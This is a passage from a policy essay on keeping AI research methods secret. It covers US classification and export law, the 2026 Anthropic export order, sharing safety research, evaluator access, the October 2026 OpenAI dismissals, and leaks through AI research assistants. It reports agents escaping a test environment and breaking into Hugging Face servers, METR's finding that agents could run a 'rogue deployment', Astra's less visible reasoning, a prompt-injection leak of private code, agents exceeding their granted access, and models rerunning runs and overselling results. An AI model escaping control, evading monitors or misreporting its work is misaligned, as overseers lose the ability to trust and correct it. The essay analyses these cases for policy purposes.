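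Judge Robert Warren granted the order anyway. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers contained historical information, that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed such an order, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from the amateur researcher Chuck Hansen that described a very similar design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

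One trial judge has accepted the born-secret rule, but no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret. An AI company would have a better case than the magazine did, because a method that halves training costs is much less likely to lead directly to a catastrophe than a bomb design. The government also confirmed, by suing, that Morland's account was roughly right.

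### Classification and patents

Ordinary classification is based on a presidential order, Executive Order 13526 of 2009. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, paid for it or otherwise controls it. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons or technology related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage its release would do.

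A method that a company develops with its own money doesn't meet the ownership requirement for classification. The government could avoid this obstacle by funding the research, since a contract can require the company to treat the results as classified. It could also classify its own evaluation of a company's method, but that wouldn't limit what the company did with the method itself.

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, protects university research from restrictions milder than classification. Although officials had worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science, the directive left the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the proper tool where national security required control. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so the directive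 covers an academic paper on training but not a company's private training methods. The directive is a policy that a president could replace, and it didn't settle any free speech questions.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the peacetime successor to the wartime patent program that Gross studied, covers privately owned ideas, but only if somebody tries to patent them. When a defense agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. Disobeying is punishable by up to two years in prison, and inventors who comply can ask for compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

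In 1978 the NSA obtained such an order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. After protests, the government lifted the order within months. An AI company can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and a company with a secret recipe wouldn't apply anyway.

### When a conversation is an export

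The Export Administration Regulations are the existing rules most likely to reach AI methods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them to control items with both civilian and military uses. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Mayer Brown, the underlying statute defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use something, even in intangible form, which can include spoken advice.

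Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in San Francisco. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons.

The rule applies only to technology that Commerce controls, usually by putting it on a public list. That list has long included know-how for making advanced chips, but not methods for training language models. The regulations also exclude anything the owner has made freely available to the public, as well as fundamental research, defined much as it is in NSDD-189. A company that needed a license to explain a method to a Chinese engineer could therefore avoid the requirement by posting the method online.

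Courts have punished private transfers of technical data. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of violations that included giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The case fell under the separate rules for military technology, which, according to Lawfare, cover any information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defense article. A general AI training method would probably fall outside those rules unless the government listed it as military.

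### Encryption code as speech

Officials once tried to apply export law to publication as well. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that this required an arms export license, and he sued in 1995.

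Bernstein won in the trial court, which held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled.

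In 2000, in a case brought by law professor Peter Junger, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It left open how much protection code gets when the government has a serious security reason to restrict it. A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge might survive a First Amendment challenge. A training recipe written in ordinary English presumably has at least as strong a claim to be speech as a program does.

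| Law | Does it reach a company's own unpublished method? | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Only for nuclear information | One judge allowed it in 1979 |
| Executive Order 13526 | Only if the government owns or controls the method | Yes, for people who accept its terms |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if the company seeks a patent | Yes, while an order lasts |
| Export Administration Regulations | Yes, once Commerce controls the method | Not under the current exclusions |

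### Proposals for AI

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It exempted openly published weights and did not control training methods. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation".

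Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a much broader bill in January 2025. It would have banned exports of American AI technology and intellectual property to China and barred Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. It would have covered training methods and much ordinary academic collaboration. The Senate sent it to committee and took no vote on it that year. A House committee approved a narrower bill, the ENFORCE Act, in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, it would have let BIS require licenses for exporting risky AI systems and make American laboratories run security checks before working with laboratories linked to China's military.

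On 12 June 2026, without a new law, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards against hacking, a flaw the company considered minor. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

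Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters are routine for chip sales to named Chinese customers, but that nobody had used one this broadly. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

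The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, and that BIS had advised companies for years that remote use of software isn't an export. One customer sued, but the early withdrawal makes a useful ruling unlikely.

A letter about a training method would have a somewhat stronger basis. A recipe is clearly information for developing something, and an engineer who explains it transfers all of it. Just Security has argued that export rules fit badly with models that answer anonymous users but suit discrete transfers between known parties, which is usually how a recipe is shared. Commerce would still have to identify the controlled item that the recipe helps make, or control the recipe itself.

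Most of the 2026 proposals would not control methods. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in June, would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills on enforcement and on monitoring China's AI industry (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). None would control training methods. One would require annual reports that cover illicit attempts to acquire intellectual property, and a House committee had already approved the House version 47–0. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) proposes using existing law to stop American companies from selling custom training data to Chinese laboratories. Such data is an input to training, and its sale is much easier to define and detect than a conversation about methods.

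### Control by request

The government has also influenced research just by asking. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it's unclear whether they all did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

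On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings, consulted the government about what to disclose, and decided not to publish their methods.

The NSA had tried something similar. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida, whose patent application had been subject to the earlier secrecy order, was on the committee and dissented. A voluntary system should work better with three large companies that want the government's goodwill than with hundreds of professors. But a company that receives a request has no criteria to check and no ruling to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit panel found the same faults in the encryption rules. And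 since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third, perhaps in another country, could too.

### A national project

The most ambitious proposal is to bring frontier research inside the government. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would run an AGI project, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. A government project would solve the ownership problem, because the government can classify what it pays for. It could also do the vetting and monitoring that, as Toner told the Senate, state employment law may discourage companies from doing. Strict security would also no longer put one laboratory behind its rivals.

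Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons like this are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the Manhattan Project had a single customer, while AI companies fund their research by selling the resulting products to the public. A secret project would have to replace that income or keep releasing models that reveal some of what it had learned.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, object that denying foreigners access pushes them toward Chinese models. The day after the June order, Z.AI released an open model and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Their objection is a good argument against controlling products, but it is much weaker against controlling methods, because foreign customers never had access to those.

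### Would it work?

Before controlling an emerging technology, American officials must by law consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would be effective. All three considerations weigh against controlling AI methods.

AI methods are hard to define in a rule. The diffusion rule could use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations because a developer can count operations. A rule covering any method that doubles training efficiency would be much vaguer, because the gain from a method can depend on the scale of the training run, as the transformer's did. In January 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a precise rule for software that uses AI to analyze satellite images. It applied only to programs that combined four features, including a graphical interface for picking out objects and a particular way of matching their rotation,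 so a developer could avoid the rule by leaving out one feature.

Foreign laboratories can also learn what to look for from a precise entry on a public list. A private letter avoids this, but then other companies that hold the same method won't know to protect it.

The workforce is the largest practical obstacle. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures indicating that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the laboratories' engineers. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. Still, a company would have to divide its research teams by immigration status, and a recently hired Chinese researcher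 might need a license to attend a meeting. The researcher could instead take a job in Beijing or London and bring along everything they had learned. Toner wants narrow checks that identify individuals who shouldn't have access.

Controls on methods can also come too late. If rivals would find an idea at a combined rate of one discovery per year, and Commerce takes six months to write a rule, the chance that at least one of them already has it is

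$$1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%.$$

A letter could arrive within days, but it would bind only American companies and others within reach of American law. A Chinese laboratory that found the idea independently could publish it soon after the letter, and the control would then have little purpose.

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a mistake. Toner lists what the public and government most need from AI companies, including test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how far AI is automating their research. Very little of this would reveal how to reproduce a company's methods, so a narrow control on methods could still allow companies to share it, but classifying a whole project probably would not. An employee who thought a training method was making models deceptive could then tell only people with the right clearance, which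 would exclude any outside tester without it.

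## Can safety research be shared without giving away capabilities?

Even when no government classifies AI research, a company can give away capabilities by sharing its safety work. Much of that work is about getting models to do what people want, which also makes them better products.

### A safety method that became a product

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Six researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. The group, which included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, was concerned about safety. Designers usually wrote a formula for the reward, and a system could score well on the formula without doing what they meant.

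With RLHF, a person watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives attempts $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that the person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

When $A$ scores one point higher than $B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is 73 percent. The system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The researchers taught a simulated robot to backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

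The method became commercially important about five years later. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Applying RLHF to a full-size model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

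Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that RLHF had only a small effect on the pace of AI progress, since simpler techniques worked nearly as well, and that researchers needed a basic method in place before they could study harder safety problems. He had an obvious stake in that conclusion, and ChatGPT's success makes his first claim hard to accept in full. But five years passed between the paper and ChatGPT, so publishing the idea wasn't enough to make it valuable.

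### Other safety work

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has contributed to new model designs, though it seems far from products. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Other researchers, mainly at Stanford, used this behavior to test designs meant to replace attention, which needs much more computation on long texts. Earlier replacements did badly, so the group designed H3 to pass the test. A later design, Hyena, also drew on interpretability findings.

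Neither design has displaced the transformer, so rivals probably gained little. Still, when Anthropic published its description of existing models, it could hardly have guessed that the work would help someone design new ones.

Evaluations of dangerous behavior give away much less. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. A rival can't use that finding to train a better model.

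Published evaluations can still give away useful information. A very high score shows rivals that an ability is achievable, as o1's scores did, and developers can train on published test questions. Details of how testers fooled a monitoring system could help an attacker, but evaluators can usually publish the result without them.

Sharing safety research is hardest when the secret technique itself causes the safety problem. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but left less of its thinking visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth", a term that usually refers to running text through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, so they wanted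 to know how much of it was now missing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable.

A developer can answer part of that question without describing the technique. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how easily people can monitor their models. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to file this information with the EU's AI Office. Outsiders can use such a score to see whether there is a problem, but researchers trying to fix it would probably need to see the design.

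### Rules for deciding what to release

Companies increasingly review papers one at a time, and reviewers need a rule for sorting them. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* sorts research by purpose. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish work aimed at making models better at any sort of task, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It put RLHF in a separate category of methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and acknowledged that such methods are often economically valuable. RLHF shows the weakness of the rule, because a paper's purpose doesn't determine how readers use it.

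The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose a stricter default in 2018, keeping most of its new results "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". The usual reason for a release would be a specific expected safety benefit. Two years later, the institute said that the research program behind the policy had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work contained anything useful, and other researchers may since have repeated its mistakes.

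Another approach is to release findings without training details. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider how this would apply to models that companies use in their own research. They want developers to disclose, for example, how they divide computing power between internal and public models, and what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. Rivals could infer from the division of computing power that a big project was under way, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough summary and giving exact figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by a nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest a short delay before disclosing how an internal model is related to public ones.

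This works for facts about a model but much less well for methods. If the 2017 paper had reported only that RLHF worked, other developers couldn't have used it to make their models safer.

Companies can also share with each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in 2025. It covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) notes that the agreement is voluntary.

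Von Hippel's model of the steel mills suggests that such an agreement can last, because a company gains a lot from learning about a new way to defeat its safeguards and very little from being the only one that knows. A better training method for safe behavior, which the three categories leave out, is different because it may also win customers.

### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators can look at things that a company won't publish. For its risk report, METR got access to the four companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. The terms were:

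- Each company could approve, redact or anonymize its own non-public information.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved such information for the report.
- The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report.

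The last term was an improvement because some earlier agreements had let companies approve METR's reports. But METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgment. The public also can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

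Sharing a secret with outside evaluators adds people who could leak it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret in a year, adding five evaluators to 20 employees cuts the chance that it stays secret for the year from 82 to 78 percent. METR (2026) describes its rules meant to limit this risk, which include six confidentiality levels and an animal codename for each unreleased model, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. METR lists "Confirming we don't have access to something" as an easy mistake to make, because a series of denials can reveal the answer by elimination. METR also reported that attackers stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

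Evaluators can also check what a company removes from a public document. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and METR (2026) reviewed both the report and the redactions in the public version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it criticized several of the supporting arguments.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. They rank audits on four levels and think the top two, which would rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible.

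### What California's law lets companies redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk publicly and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

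A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law doesn't let a company redact information because it is embarrassing. But the company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret, and the definition is broad enough to cover most unpublished technical facts. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check a redaction before publication. The five-year rule helps only if an investigator later asks for the unredacted original.

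SB 53 also bars companies from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, partly concerned what employees may tell an evaluator. In July 2026 the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

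Members of Congress wanted OpenAI to disclose more. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, said that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs Casar had asked for.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information-handling rules, and did not link the misconduct to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

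The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information. They also feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. Each gave a separate account of the reasons:

| Researcher | Account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said verbally that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and "Talking to METR was my job" |
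| Wang | OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting and which Wang had asked the IT staff to remove |
| Balesni | OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests |

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

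Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. The accounts fit either a real pattern of rule-breaking or a company looking for reasons to remove people it found troublesome. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without repeating the leaked information, but it could let an independent person read the investigation. METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, so its relationship with OpenAI had not visibly ended, though the testers may have finished their work before the firings.

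A similar dispute followed Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024. By his account, the official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive details. OpenAI said that his internal complaints did not lead to his dismissal.

### Weighing secrecy against speed

Companies have an incentive to treat bad news as a trade secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. This is one critic's account, but the METR terms show that even cooperative companies want control over what outsiders learn.

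The argument against publishing safety methods is that they speed everyone up, though how much depends on the method. At the growth rates used earlier, a safety method that also doubled training efficiency would move a rival forward by about three months, and most methods would do much less. Publishing also matters less if rivals would have found the method anyway, and adopting it may make their models safer.

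So the worry about speed is a reasonable objection to publishing a few powerful training methods. It is a poor reason to hide test results, incidents or the limits of a company's monitoring, which give rivals almost no help. A workable test for release would ask:

1. Who has to know this for anyone to be safer?
2. How far would it move a competent rival forward, and how soon would the rival find it anyway?
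3. Would a version without the settings, design or test questions serve the same purpose?
4. Would the company still withhold it if it made the company look good?

If the answer to the last question is no, the company shouldn't be the one to decide, and an evaluator or regulator should see the full version. The table applies the test to the earlier cases.

| Work | Who needs it | What a rival gains | Reasonable release |
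|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as of 2017 | Other developers | Little at first, a lot by 2022 | Full paper |
| Induction heads | Safety researchers | A test for new designs | Full paper |
| Dangerous-behavior results | Public, regulators | Almost nothing | Results, without the details of successful attacks |
| Astra's technique | Evaluators, regulators | Possibly a lot | Public monitoring score, with the design shown under confidentiality |
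| Logs of escaped agents | Evaluators | Reasoning text to train on | Full logs for evaluators, excerpts for the public |

RLHF would have passed the test for publication, because a reviewer in 2017 would have seen it applied only to a simulated backflip and some games. No review can reliably predict a use five years away, and a policy of withholding everything that might someday be useful would have kept other researchers from studying and improving it.

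Reviewers also need a deadline, because without one a delay can block a paper as effectively as a refusal. Two weeks seems long enough for most papers. Before evaluators start an investigation, the company should agree with them in writing which subjects its staff may discuss and who can approve exceptions. In a dispute like Korbak's, an independent reviewer could compare the messages with the agreement.

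## What changes when AI systems do the research?

AI companies now have to keep their secret methods from leaking through their own AI systems, as well as through the few outside evaluators who are shown a method. The AI systems write code for new models, run experiments and increasingly choose the next experiment. Rivals' systems may also find the same methods independently.

### How much of the research AI can do

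*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments. It has eight open-ended tasks in areas such as curating pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two per task. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. The model or person described experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI coding agent did all the programming, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the scores.

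For each task they compared the model with the best human attempt:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the best expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{compute the model needed to reach the same score}}.$$

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

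The tasks came with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. The models also succeeded mainly by tuning and combining published techniques. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

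Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently done this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Their paper was not in either model's training data. Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by borrowing from older methods, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

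That evidence covers one method and two models, and newer models have come out since. In other tests, too, AI systems did better at engineering than at research. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as people using an older model did in eight. But in the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, and the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

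### Secrets that an assistant can read

A coding assistant is more useful when it can search all of a company's code, but it can then show people code they don't have permission to open. In RAND's imaginary company, Dr. Chen needed two approvals at ISL4 to get a summary of the ALPINE team's training recipe. With an unrestricted assistant, she could ask for help with her own training script and get ALPINE's settings in the answer. She might not realize where they came from, and no message would pass through the channel the company monitors.

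Attackers can exploit the same access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let an attacker extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects. The attack used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the assistant will read.

The obvious fix is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. But an assistant that could read everything could warn a team that another team had already tried its idea and failed. Compartments already make such warnings rare. Even telling a team only that an idea didn't work would reveal a negative result, so a company would have to decide which warnings justify the leak.

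Agents' logs are another target because they can hold the details of many experiments. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn extracted 1,173 experiments, each with a self-contained description and a score, from 120 attempts. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and those notes need the same protection as the logs.

Outside vendors hold some research secrets. RAND lists cloud providers, chat software, code-hosting services and security tools that read the codebase. An AI startup that uses another company's coding assistant may be sending its training code to a company that also trains frontier models. Agents have sometimes gone beyond the access their operators meant to give them, so companies need to enforce access limits outside the model.

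### Secrets in the weights

An AI assistant can look up a document when somebody asks a question, or developers can train the model on the document, which stores some of its content in the weights. A company can block a lookup for one user or delete the document for everyone, but it has no equally simple way to remove one research method from a trained model.

Epoch AI's experiment shows that research methods can end up in a model's weights. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, scored highest on the same task by building on a partial version of SDPO. Astra had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but its write-up never mentioned the method. Although the SDPO paper was public, a model trained on a company's internal reports could presumably reproduce an unpublished method in the same way. An engineer would then see another team's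 secret presented as the agent's own idea.

When a model is trained on a company's internal research, its weights and the company's methods are no longer separate assets. Someone who steals the weights can question the model about that research for as long as they like. If the company sells access to the model, customers can question it too, and limits on how fast data leaves the servers won't stop a one-page answer.

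How much a thief would gain is less clear. Fable 5.1, whose training data also probably included the SDPO paper, tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model fell short of the original result. For now, a method extracted from a model is probably about as useful as a good description of the method, and much less useful than the working code.

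From ISL2, RAND's main rule is that companies shouldn't use their most sensitive methods indiscriminately to train models that outsiders can use. Somebody should review each use, and the resulting model should stay inside the same security boundary as the material. At ISL3 and above, each compartment has its own boundary, so a strict reading would require separately trained assistants for ALPINE and SUMMIT. It would be cheaper to train one assistant without any compartment's secrets and let it look up only what each user is allowed to read.

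Under the ISL4 ban on cloud-hosted coding assistants, OpenAI or Anthropic could run its own models on its own servers and lose little. A startup would have to run an open-weight model, which would probably be several months behind the best closed ones.

Companies publish little about what their internal assistants can read. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. They also cite Anthropic's statements that it used its Mythos model widely late in the model's development, and that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. These statements don't cover which files the models could open or whether the companies train on internal research. If reports about OpenAI's leak-hunting version of ChatGPT are right, at least one system there can search documents and messages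 across many teams. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, whether access is tiered, and whether the company logs how they use them.

### Could fewer people know each method?

Automation could also make secrets safer. If agents implement a method and run the experiments, fewer engineers need to understand the method. Agents don't leave for other employers or have friends at rival companies. A company can limit which files an agent opens, record every file it reads, and delete the session afterward.

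Some of RAND's ISL3 measures suit agents better than people. One is to issue credentials that expire soon after a specific task. Another is to assemble the sensitive parts of a system only while a job is running and then remove them. This works less well with people, because an engineer who had seen the parts assembled would still remember them.

TasteVal also offers a rare measurement of the downside of dividing up the work. The agent that designed the experiments never saw the code, and two AI monitors checked the messages passing in each direction. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn had a single agent do everything, using the same model, Opus 4.8.

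| Setup | Multiplier compared with the best expert | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate designer and programmer, with monitors | 0.84 | $190 |
| One agent with access to everything but the test scores | 0.80 | $101 |

Dividing the work had no measurable effect on performance and roughly doubled the cost. The margin of error is wide, so the division could have reduced efficiency by as much as 31 percent. A company would also need a stricter division, because in this test the designer still planned the whole method and lacked only the code and the test data. Still, doubling the cost of an agent's attempt is a small expense for a company that might otherwise slow all its researchers by 10 percent, and agents won't quit over restrictive rules.

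The gain is limited because people still have to check the work, and they can't do that without understanding the method. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups made weak methods look new and useful. A company that let only agents see a method would have nobody who could catch such mistakes.

The other limit is that copies of an agent share the same weaknesses. A trick that fools one of 20 employees may fail on the rest, but a prompt injection that works on one of 1,000 agents running the same model will probably work on most of them. The leak formula for people assumes each person leaks independently, so it would make a large group of agents look safer than it is.

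### How much faster could rivals rediscover a method?

Suppose AI multiplies the rate at which rivals find ideas by $m$. In the earlier rediscovery model, with $k$ rivals who each find the idea at a rate of $r$ per year, the chance that nobody has found it after $t$ years becomes

$$P(t) = e^{-mkrt}.$$

The table uses the earlier example of a combined rate $kr$ of one discovery per year. The last two columns add leaks, assuming each person who knows the method has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it.

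| Rediscovery rate | Chance that no rival finds it in a year | Median wait | Average time alone, 200 people know | Average time alone, 20 people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 37% | 8.3 months | 4.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Doubled | 14% | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 5.5 months |
| Five times | 0.7% | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 2.3 months |

Cutting the number of people from 200 to 20, which gained six months at the old rate, gains two and a half months at the doubled rate and less than three weeks at five times the rate. If automation made that cut possible but also sped up rivals, the two effects would cancel at about 2.8 times the old rate, because

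$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 2.8} = \frac{1}{2 + 1}.$$

A company that already limits a method to 50 people has less to gain from automation. If automation cut that number to 5, the effects would cancel at only about 1.5 times the old rate.

If the whole field speeds up, a shorter lead is still worth having because more progress happens each month. But a pretraining run can take months, so a company with a two-month lead on a method may not finish even one run before a rival has the method too.

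### Which effect is stronger so far?

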